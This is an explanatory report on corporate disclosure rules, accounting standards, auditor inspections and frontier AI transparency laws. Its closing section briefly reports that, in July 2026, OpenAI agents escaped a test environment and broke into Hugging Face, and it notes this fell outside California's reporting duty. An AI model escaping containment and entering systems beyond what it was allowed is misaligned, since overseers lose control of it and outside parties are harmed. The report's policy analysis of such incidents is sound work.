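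### AI as reader and writer

AI makes length much less of an obstacle. Van Ess's article on Anthropic's filing was about analysing 1.5 million words in 22 minutes. Software can also compare this year's report with last year's, a check that the investors studied in *Lazy Prices* evidently neglected.

*Bloated Disclosures* (2023), by Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev, used ChatGPT to summarize companies' filings and calls with analysts. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and explained share price movements better. Companies with the most bloated disclosures, meaning those that shrank most when summarized, had less efficient share prices. But Nikolaev withdrew the paper from its online archive in October 2025, so these findings need confirmation from other work. The summaries might also have favored details that later news in the model's training data had shown to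 matter.

Companies have meanwhile learned to write for software. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Many investors' programs judged a report's tone by counting negative words. An older Harvard dictionary classed words such as "liability" as negative, though they are neutral in accounting, so in 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer words from the new list than companies with few machine readers, but their use of the Harvard words showed no such shift. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, so the list probably caused the difference.

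Cao and colleagues found a similar change after Google released a more advanced language model, BERT, in 2018. Companies softened their wording more if they needed to raise money and less if they faced a greater risk of lawsuits. Today's models are harder to fool by swapping a few words, but a company can test its draft on the same model its investors use and keep rewriting until the model's summary sounds good.

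AI also writes some of the filings. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from American companies' risk factors between 2019 and 2024. The number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Sections written with more AI were shorter and easier to read, but investors seemed to learn less from them. AI may not have caused the loss, since companies with little to say may have relied on it more. But a model trained on thousands of old filings plausibly tends to produce their average wording.

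A model can make "we refused three in ten applicants" sound gentler, but changing the 30 per cent figure would make the report false. This is another reason for an AI law to require defined, tagged figures first, with prose used mainly to explain why the figures changed.

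## Making accounts comparable across countries

Companies in different countries often define the same figure differently. In 1993, Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes cars, showed how much this can matter by publishing its profit under two sets of rules.

### Two results for one year

Daimler-Benz wanted to list its shares in New York. The SEC required foreign companies to reconcile their accounts by showing what their profit and the owners' stake would have been under US rules and explaining the differences. In *The Listing of Shares of Daimler-Benz in the U.S. Securities Market*, SEC chairman Breeden (1993) announced that the SEC and Daimler-Benz had completed their talks. On 5 October 1993, Daimler-Benz became the first German company on the New York Stock Exchange.

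The half-year figures below come from The Independent (1993), and the others come from Daimler-Benz's annual report, *Positioning for the future*. All are in billions of German marks.

| Period | German rules | US rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Profit of 1.5 | Profit of 1.4 |
| First half of 1993 | Small profit | Loss of 0.9 |
| 1993 | Profit of 0.6 | Loss of 1.8 |

German law and GAAP gave similar results in 1992, but the results diverged when business turned bad, mainly because German law allowed much larger provisions. Provisions are amounts that a company deducts from profit for costs it expects. Suppose a company earns 100 in one year and loses 20 in the next. If it sets aside 40 in the first year for vague risks and adds it back to profit in the second, it reports profits of 60 and 20. The total is still 80, but the accounts no longer show a loss in the second year.

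In 1993 Daimler-Benz moved its German accounts closer to US methods, partly by releasing old provisions. The change added DM 2.6 billion to its German profit before tax. Under US GAAP, the excess provisions had never counted as an expense, so releasing them could not count as income. The company admitted that its operating result, a loss of DM 3.3 billion, showed the trend more clearly than its reported profit.

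German rules sometimes made a company look weaker than GAAP would have. Before other adjustments, Daimler-Benz's shareholders' equity was DM 5.8 billion lower under German rules. This caution suited lenders, because a company that reports less profit has less to pay out in dividends. But shareholders could not tell whether a profit came from selling cars or from releasing provisions made in earlier years.

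Reconciliation exposed the difference without requiring Germany and the United States to agree on a definition of profit. The same method could work for AI-driven lenders. Suppose 1,000 people start an application with a lender's AI agent, 200 give up halfway and the agent refuses 160 of the other 800. The refusal rate is 20 per cent in a country that counts only completed applications and 36 per cent in one that counts the people who gave up as refusals. If the lender published both rates and explained the gap, readers in either country could compare the lender with their own.

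### One set of standards for most of the world

Reconciliation is expensive for a company listed in several countries, so accountants also tried to write common standards. An international committee began writing them in 1973, but few countries required its early standards, which allowed many alternatives. In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a full-time body in London, took over. It writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS).

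A 2002 European Union law required listed companies to use IFRS in their consolidated accounts from 2005, which gave the standards their first large group of compulsory users. Australia and South Africa switched at about the same time, and Canada and South Korea followed in 2011. More than 140 countries and territories now require IFRS for most listed companies. China and India have national standards close to IFRS, and Japan lets companies choose whether to use IFRS.

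The United States first tried to bring the two sets of rules together. In 2002 FASB and the IASB agreed at Norwalk, Connecticut, to make their standards compatible. They eventually issued almost identical standards on revenue, but FASB kept two classes of lease for the company renting the asset, while the IASB kept one.

In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP if they used IFRS exactly as the IASB had written it. Investors lost the second set of figures, but the loss probably mattered less than it would have in 1993, because IFRS, like US GAAP, forbids provisions for vague risks. A year later the SEC proposed a timetable under which American companies might have had to switch to IFRS starting in 2014.

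The SEC never voted on whether American companies should adopt IFRS, and a staff report in July 2012 made no recommendation. The staff thought the standards were generally of high quality, but found that countries applied them unevenly and that the IASB relied heavily on money from the large audit firms. Switching would also have been costly for American companies, since many laws and loan contracts refer to GAAP.

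In September 2025 SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards*. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* reports that he also wanted the foundation that runs the IASB to stop supporting a second board, which writes sustainability standards. The foundation replied that it was halfway through a two-year programme to develop a long-term funding strategy. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* names Shell and Rio Tinto among the companies that benefit from the current rule.

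Atkins has a point, since FASB's history shows how donors can pressure a standard-setter. But no authority can levy a worldwide fee like the one that finances FASB, and a threat from the SEC is also pressure. In December 2025 the SEC's accountants warned of a "serious risk of fragmentation" over the funding gap, according to Thomson Reuters' *Outlook 2026* (2026). At about the same time, the SEC said it wanted American and international standard-setters to cooperate more.

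The SEC is separately considering which companies should count as foreign for these purposes. Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP* explains that a company might have to trade substantially outside the United States, or list on a major foreign exchange, to keep its concessions. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Foreign Private Issuers* (2026) reports that the SEC asked for comments in June 2025 but had not formally proposed a change by mid-2026.

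### The same standards, applied differently

The EU adopted IFRS with exceptions. In 2004 it left out two parts of IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, because of objections, particularly from French banks. It adopted one of those parts the next year, after the IASB had rewritten it. The other exception remains, and gives banks more freedom in accounting for contracts that protect them against changes in interest rates. Because of such exceptions, the SEC's 2007 decision covered only IFRS as the IASB had written them.

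In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments wanted IAS 39 loosened further. The standard generally did not let banks move a security out of the categories they had to report at market value, while American rules allowed this in rare cases. The European Commission was ready to remove more of the standard if the IASB did not act. On 13 October the IASB amended the standard without public consultation, and the EU adopted the change two days later.

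The amendment also let banks backdate the move to 1 July. Suppose a bank held a bond worth €90 on 1 July and €70 on 30 September. In October it could move the bond out of the market-value category as of 1 July, and the €20 fall would no longer reduce its third-quarter profit unless the bank expected missed payments. Deutsche Bank said it avoided about €845 million of write-downs this way in a quarter for which it reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million. FASB gave way to Congress the following spring but, unlike the IASB, asked for comments first.

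Companies can also reach different figures when the text of the standard is the same. In mid-2011 several European banks held Greek government bonds that were unlikely to be repaid in full. BNP Paribas wrote down its holdings by 21 per cent, in line with a rescue plan then under discussion, while Royal Bank of Scotland wrote down its holdings by about half, closer to the market price. On €1 billion of bonds, those write-downs differ by almost €300 million. In *International Differences in IFRS Policy Choice* (2010), Erlend Kvaal and Christopher Nobes found more generally that large companies in five countries tended to keep their old national practice where IFRS allowed a choice.

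### Whether the standards or the enforcement helped

The early evidence on IFRS looked favourable. In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (2008), Holger Daske, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi studied 26 countries, with a sample that included more than 3,100 companies that had to switch to IFRS (Leuz, *Economic Consequences of IFRS Reporting*, 2008). On average, shares became more liquid around the time of the switch, meaning investors could trade them more cheaply. One measure of liquidity is the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so better public information should narrow it.

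Two of the results raised doubts about what caused the gains. The gains appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reasons to be transparent. Companies that had chosen IFRS years earlier gained again when the standards became compulsory for everyone else, although their own standards had not changed. They may have benefited from easier comparison with other companies, or from something else that happened at the same time.

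The candidates included new EU laws on market abuse, prospectuses, takeovers and continuing disclosure, which a timeline by Leuz (2015) dates to between 2004 and 2008. Some countries also changed how they enforced accounting standards.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, set out to separate these causes. They tracked liquidity every quarter and used the fact that companies do not all change standards on the same day. A company whose financial year starts in January 2005 switches six months before one whose year starts in July, but a new securities law usually reaches both at once. They also identified countries that had substantially changed enforcement, for instance by having an authority check companies' accounts on its own initiative instead of waiting for complaints. Five had done so around the time of the switch: Finland, Germany,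 the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. (Norway is outside the EU but follows its accounting rules.)

The study could then compare companies facing different combinations of changes:

| | Enforcement changed | Enforcement did not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company switched to IFRS | Liquidity rose | Little evidence of a gain |
| Company did not switch at that time | Liquidity rose by a similar amount | Used for comparison |

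Across all countries taken together, the switch to IFRS had little effect on liquidity. The gains were concentrated in five countries that also changed how they enforced reporting rules. Countries with strong legal systems that did not change their enforcement gained little, which suggests that good courts alone are not enough for IFRS to improve liquidity. Christensen and colleagues concluded that enforcement played a critical role.

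This is better evidence than the 2008 study because it includes companies that experienced only one of the two changes. But the main result depends on five countries, and the estimates are also consistent with a milder reading, that both changes helped and worked best together. Liquidity is also an indirect measure. It does not show whether an analyst in Paris found it easier to compare a German company with a Spanish one, or whether the accounts were true. Germany's new review panel, one of the changes counted in the study, did not uncover the fraud at Wirecard.

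Even so, the result suggests that countries should not start with a treaty that defines a refused loan. If one country rechecked its lenders' files and another did not, lenders in both could publish a 20 per cent refusal rate under the same definition, but investors and borrowers would have good reason to trust only the rate from the country that rechecked.

### Inspecting auditors in China

The PCAOB must inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors based abroad. For years China refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, citing its sovereignty and its laws on state secrets, so they could not check the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. The risk became obvious in 2020, when Luckin, a coffee chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about 2.2 billion yuan (over $300 million) of sales.

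Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. It works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting audit firms completely.
2. If so, companies that use those firms must make extra disclosures in their annual reports.
3. If the obstruction lasts for a set number of consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in the companies' shares. The limit was three years, and Congress cut it to two in December 2022.

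The Act thus punishes the companies for their government's refusal. A Chinese company needed Beijing's permission to hand over its auditor's files, but it could tell the government what losing its American investors would cost.

In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. It reached an agreement with Chinese officials in August 2022. The PCAOB chose KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm without consulting those officials, according to TMTPost, and its inspectors could read complete files and interview the auditors. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier finding. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that the board credited the Act's leverage. This is plausible, since years of negotiation without such a threat had not produced full access.

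The inspections found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits covered by the first reports, published in May 2023, although high deficiency rates are common when inspectors first visit a firm. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million. In July 2025 it permanently barred a small Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

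Critics doubt that the access is as complete as the PCAOB says. Lawmakers complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott that the agreement lets Beijing control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. The SEC says in a fact sheet, quoted in the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*, that the agreement does not allow withholding or redaction for any reason. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right because the inspection files are secret. In February 2026 Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would make Chinese auditors one of their main issues. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reports that they would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

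The agreement was still operating in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first by a PCAOB chair since the agreement took effect.

Some members of Congress now want Chinese companies off American exchanges for reasons that have little to do with audits. In July 2026 two of them asked the SEC to consider restricting companies on security grounds, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Sen. Rick Scott Call on SEC to Restrict Capital Flows* (2026). This could undermine the audit agreement, because Beijing has less reason to let the inspectors in if it expects its companies to lose their listings whatever it does.

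A company can also avoid inspection by leaving the market. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, said they would withdraw from the New York exchange. The Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so the Act does not apply to them. A country would have more leverage over foreign AI developers if it made inspection a condition of selling AI services to its residents, because developers can find other investors more easily than they can replace a large country's customers.

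## How to tell whether compelled disclosure worked

Researchers could separate the effect of IFRS from that of enforcement because the two did not change everywhere at once. The American acts of 1933 and 1934 are harder to evaluate. Within about two years they covered almost every company on an exchange, which left no similar group of listed companies for comparison. They also took effect during the Depression, while the government was reorganising the banks and leaving the gold standard. If investors did better after 1934, researchers have to work out how much of the improvement came from the economic recovery.

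Counting frauds is not a reliable way to tell whether compelled disclosure worked, because hidden frauds can't be counted. A drop in cases, like the SEC's since 2024, may mean that companies are committing less fraud or that regulators are catching less of it.

### New issues before and after the SEC

The economist George Stigler objected that a large official study of the securities markets had recommended stricter rules without testing whether they would work. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he tested the existing rules himself. He took all new issues of industrial shares above $2.5 million from 1923 to 1928 and above $5 million from 1949 to 1955, and followed their prices for five years. To remove the effect of booms and slumps, he measured each share against the market average, so a share that rose by 10 per cent while the market rose by 25 per cent scored 88.

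| Years after issue | Issued 1923–28 | Issued 1949–55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

New shares were bad investments in both periods. The later ones held up better after the first year, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler attributed the difference mainly to the many issues of 1928, which had little time to become established before the Depression. He concluded that registration had "no important effect" on the quality of new securities, and doubted that the SEC had saved their buyers a dollar after counting its costs.

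In a reply the same year, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman argued that Stigler had explained away the results that favoured the SEC, including better performance in later years and much less variation between shares. After one year, the standard deviation, a measure of how far results spread around their average, was 43.7 points for the shares of the 1920s and 23.9 for those of the 1950s. Stigler called this puzzling and suspected that the SEC had mostly kept new companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 issues of ordinary shares in 1923–27, but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. The smaller spread could therefore mean that buyers knew better what they were getting, or that risky companies had stopped selling to the public, and a comparison of two periods twenty years apart cannot separate these explanations.

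The article was still a turning point in how academics saw the SEC, according to ProMarket, an online magazine at Stigler's own university.

In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared two groups of companies on the New York Stock Exchange over the same period. About 62 per cent of the companies he studied had already published their sales before the 1934 Act, which forced the rest to start. If investors valued the new information, shares in the second group should have behaved differently from those in the first once the Act took effect. Benston found no such difference and concluded that the Act had done investors no measurable good. However, nearly all the companies already published their net income, so he tested only the value of adding sales figures, not the value of auditing accounts or punishing false ones.

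*The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information* (Simon 1989) tests whether the Act helped most with the issues investors knew least about. It separates companies selling shares for the first time from those with a record, and issues on the New York exchange, which vetted companies, from issues elsewhere. Before the Act, investors paid about the right price on average where information was easy to get, but overpaid for shares in new companies off the New York exchange. Issues of that kind did better after the Act. Investors' forecasting errors also became significantly smaller. This is the best evidence for the Act, although Stigler's objection, that risky companies had disappeared from the market, also applies to the smaller errors.

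### Companies that joined later

Congress created a better test in 1964, when it extended the reporting duty to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter. Companies on the exchanges had been reporting for thirty years, so they could serve as a comparison. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) found that shares in the over-the-counter companies most affected by the law outperformed those of similar listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent from the time the law was proposed until it took effect. Other events could have contributed over such a long period. But the shares also gained about 3.5 per cent in the few weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply, and that gain is harder to attribute to other causes.

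Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of compliance. They could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who may have found it harder to enrich themselves once they had to report. That part of the gain would benefit outside shareholders without making the economy richer.

The result was worse for small companies. Until 1999, a company could have its shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system for dealers in small companies, without filing anything with the SEC. A new rule then required companies to keep their filings current to stay on the system. According to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004), the rule took effect in phases over twelve months ending in June 2000, and companies that did not comply could still be quoted elsewhere, such as on the Pink Sheets.

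More than 2,600 companies left the board. In *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, Bushee and Leuz (2005) concluded that the rule had imposed significant costs on smaller companies and forced them off. Shares in the companies that started filing became easier to trade. But these companies had chosen to comply, presumably because they expected to gain, so their experience is weak evidence of what the others would have gained by staying.

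The rule benefited companies that had been filing all along. Their duties did not change, but their share prices rose and their shares became permanently easier to trade. Investors may have trusted the whole board more once every company on it had to report, or found it easier to judge one company when they could see its competitors' figures.

This spillover is also a problem for Benston's test. If the 1934 Act made the whole stock exchange more trustworthy, it would have helped the companies that already published their sales as well as those that did not. Benston would then have found no difference between the two groups even if the Act had worked well.

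### Estimating the frauds nobody found

Arthur Andersen's collapse gave researchers an unusual way to estimate hidden fraud. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American companies when the Enron scandal broke. These companies all needed new auditors, who had strong reasons to scrutinize what Andersen had approved. Journalists and short sellers were also searching Andersen's client list for similar frauds.

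Suppose fraud is found at 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients and 2 in every 100 other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed every case, then 6 in 100 of the other companies also committed fraud, and ordinary scrutiny caught only a third of them.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) applied this reasoning to 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came out by the end of 2003, so the scandal could not have influenced the decision to cheat.

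| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Alleged fraud in investors' class actions | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate from the first two rows is that only one-third of frauds come to light, with a range of 24 to 45 per cent. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a serious class action. Dividing that share by one-third gives an estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit fraud in any given year.

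The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators for the years before the scandal and found no sign that they were. In 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups were caught at similar rates. The calculation also assumes that scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. It certainly didn't, but accounting for the fraud it missed would only raise the estimate of hidden fraud.

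The estimates may also be too high, because a new auditor afraid of inheriting the blame might correct an entry that a calmer one would have accepted as a fair judgement. Such corrections make up most of the first two rows. The 10 per cent figure also comes from applying a detection rate for accounting problems to a broader set of frauds. Using the class actions' own detection rate of 47 per cent would lower it to about 7 per cent. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since almost all these cases ended in settlements.

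Even the lower figure implies a lot of undetected cheating after seventy years of compelled disclosure. Disclosure may still have worked, since nobody knows how many companies would have cheated without it. Dyck and colleagues put the yearly cost of fraud in 2004 at $254 billion, against $19.9 billion for complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On those figures, the Act would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies that start cheating by one percentage point. Their study does not establish whether it did.

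### The same safety records in two places

Most of these studies measure how disclosure affected investors, but a study of American mines measured how it affected workers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include safety citations and related records in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K when a federal inspector issues an imminent danger order. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already published all of this information on its website, so the rule didn't make anything new public.

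Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners did not. Their sample included 151 SEC-registered owners (Woody, *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*). After the rule, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent at the registered owners' mines relative to the others, and injuries by 13 per cent. Labour productivity fell by 0.9 per cent, presumably because working more safely takes time.

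Investors seem to have noticed the filings more than the website. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an imminent danger order appeared in an 8-K as when it appeared only on the safety agency's site. The typical fall in the share price was 1.4 percentage points larger. Fund managers read SEC filings every day, but they may never have visited the agency's site or may have found its data hard to interpret. The company's lawyers and senior executives also have to review a filing, and they might otherwise have left safety to the managers of each mine.

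*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, by contrast, concluded that the market did not respond to coal companies' required safety disclosures. But it looked at periodic reports, which combine months of citations, and investors can react much more easily to an urgent 8-K about a single mine. The timing of the Act raises a more serious doubt. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in April 2010, three months before the Act passed. Massey was listed, and other listed owners may have become more careful for fear of being next. The comparison with unlisted owners removes the industry's general response to the disaster but not a response peculiar to listed companies.

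If the main result holds, publishing a lender's rate of wrongful refusals in its annual report or on its loan application page might do more good than putting it in a regulator's database that few people visit.

### Who gains and who pays

Judging the mining rule by share prices would have led to the wrong conclusion. When a dangerous mine drew attention, shareholders lost a little and the company lost some output. The miners gained most, but share prices do not reflect their gains.

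The same difficulty affects ordinary accounts. Suppose a reporting rule costs each of 1,000 companies $2 million a year and brings each company's own shareholders $1.5 million in benefits. The rule loses $500 million a year if judged only by its effect on shareholders. But if each report is also worth $1 million to the lenders, suppliers and competitors who read it, the rule produces a net gain of $500 million. The main economic argument for compulsion is that no company would volunteer to report on these terms, because it would bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit.

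The gains from disclosure cannot simply be added up, because some of them are other companies' losses. For example, a competitor may learn which of a company's products is most profitable and copy it. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, found that researchers generally lack evidence on these wider effects, although they are central to the case for regulation. The costs are not much better known. Stigler guessed that registration might cost 5 per cent of the value of a new share issue, but admitted that nobody had made even a rough estimate.

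The evidence is therefore strongest for requiring reports from fairly large companies with many outside shareholders, and for putting the information where people who can act on it already look. It is weak for very small companies, many of which would rather leave the market than report. None of these studies directly measured whether the reports were true.

### Tests to build in from the start

Leuz (2015), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Evidence-Informed Standard Setting and Regulation*, points out that regulators face growing pressure to show that the benefits of their rules exceed the costs. He cites *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a 2011 case in which an appeals court struck down an SEC rule because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. But an estimate made before a rule exists is mostly guesswork. Lawmakers could instead design laws so that their effects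 can be measured later.

The simplest method is to introduce the duty in stages. The Bulletin Board rule reached companies roughly in the order of their ticker symbols, which have nothing to do with honesty or size. The SEC went further with a trading rule in 2005, when it lifted a restriction on short selling for about a third of the shares in a broad index and compared them with the rest. It abolished the restriction for all shares in 2007.

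A regulator of AI-driven lenders could randomly assign them to start publishing refusal and error rates in either the first year or the second. It would need confidential figures from both groups for the year before to tell whether the early group had improved. It should also define success in advance, for example as fewer wrongful refusals in a random recheck of files, because lenders who could choose the measure afterwards would pick one that had improved.

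Spillovers complicate the lottery. If lenders in the second group see their competitors' error rates and improve their own systems early, the two groups will look alike and the rule will seem useless. Drawing lots among regions instead of lenders would reduce this problem for lenders that operate locally, but not for those that lend nationwide.

The regulator could also recreate the Andersen experiment on purpose. Suppose it oversees 2,000 lenders and picks 200 at random for an exhaustive check, in which reviewers reread every refusal from one month. They find that 18 lenders, or 9 per cent, reported false error rates. Ordinary audits of the other 1,800 find that 54, or 3 per cent, did so. Ordinary audits are then catching about a third of the false reports, and probably fewer, since even the exhaustive check will miss some. An estimate based on 18 cases is rough, but repeating the check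 every year would improve it and would also show whether a fall in detected false reports meant that lenders had become more honest or auditors less careful.

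## Reporting and audit duties for AI developers

Lawmakers have started to require disclosure from AI developers but have not included tests of this kind. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois will take effect in January 2027, and a bill is pending in Congress. The American measures cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

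### Four laws and a bill

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, became the template for the other states. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this by helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

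New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies California's requirements for these frameworks, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, has much the same text but also requires a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

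The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how developers can meet these requirements.

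The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create three tiers of duties. All developers above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would also need a framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

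| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million of revenue | Same | Same | General-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties in two steps |
| Content | Framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, but framework from 2028 | Documentation, training-data summary, risk assessment | Framework that meets federal minimum requirements; report on each new model |
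| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code allows 2 to 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | None; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly; licensed verifier reports at least every six months on the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually $1 million per violation per day |
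| Who may sue or fine | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The state fines are small for the largest developers. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the EU's formula, 3 per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of the year would come to about $1 billion.

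The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties but has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its last recorded step as a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

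The bill would also stop states from making their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. One sponsor, Scott Peters, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that uniform standards are better than fifty different ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July version explicitly leaves states free to regulate how organisations use AI and to protect children.

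### Whether New York requires an audit

None of the ten sections in New York's law requires an audit. The amendment that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January repeals the earlier text and replaces it with these ten sections, and the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has the same ten. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among a developer's duties, but Cooley correctly reports that the legislature dropped them.

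A large developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, and each model report must state how far outside evaluators took part. Apparently a developer could comply by reporting that none did. In May the amendment's sponsor, Senator Gounardes, introduced another bill (New York State Senate, 2026) to add third-party verification, which would make little sense if the law already required an audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) dates the removal of the audit earlier than Cooley does, but the discrepancy does not affect developers' current duties.

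### Who falls outside the thresholds

Computation is easier to measure than danger, but a computation threshold is a bright line, like the old 90 per cent test for leases. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the state laws entirely. As engineers learn to get the same ability from less computation, more models with dangerous abilities may fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

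Revenue is also a poor guide to risk. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion over three years on models that it uses only for its own research, and earns $20 million from consulting. Under the state laws it does not count as a large developer, so it needs no framework, and it has no model reports to publish because it never releases a model. It must still report serious incidents, but the fines in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers. The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, but a developer must exceed both limits to leave the lowest tier, so this laboratory would stay there.

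In other respects the bill's thresholds are harder to avoid than the states'. The bill adds up three years of revenue and spending instead of one year of revenue, and checks the total every month. It also counts affiliates, as the states do, but its definition is carelessly worded. Read literally, it covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a developer could argue that a subsidiary it owned directly did not count.

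### Incidents that nobody has to report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the incident did not trigger California's reporting duty.

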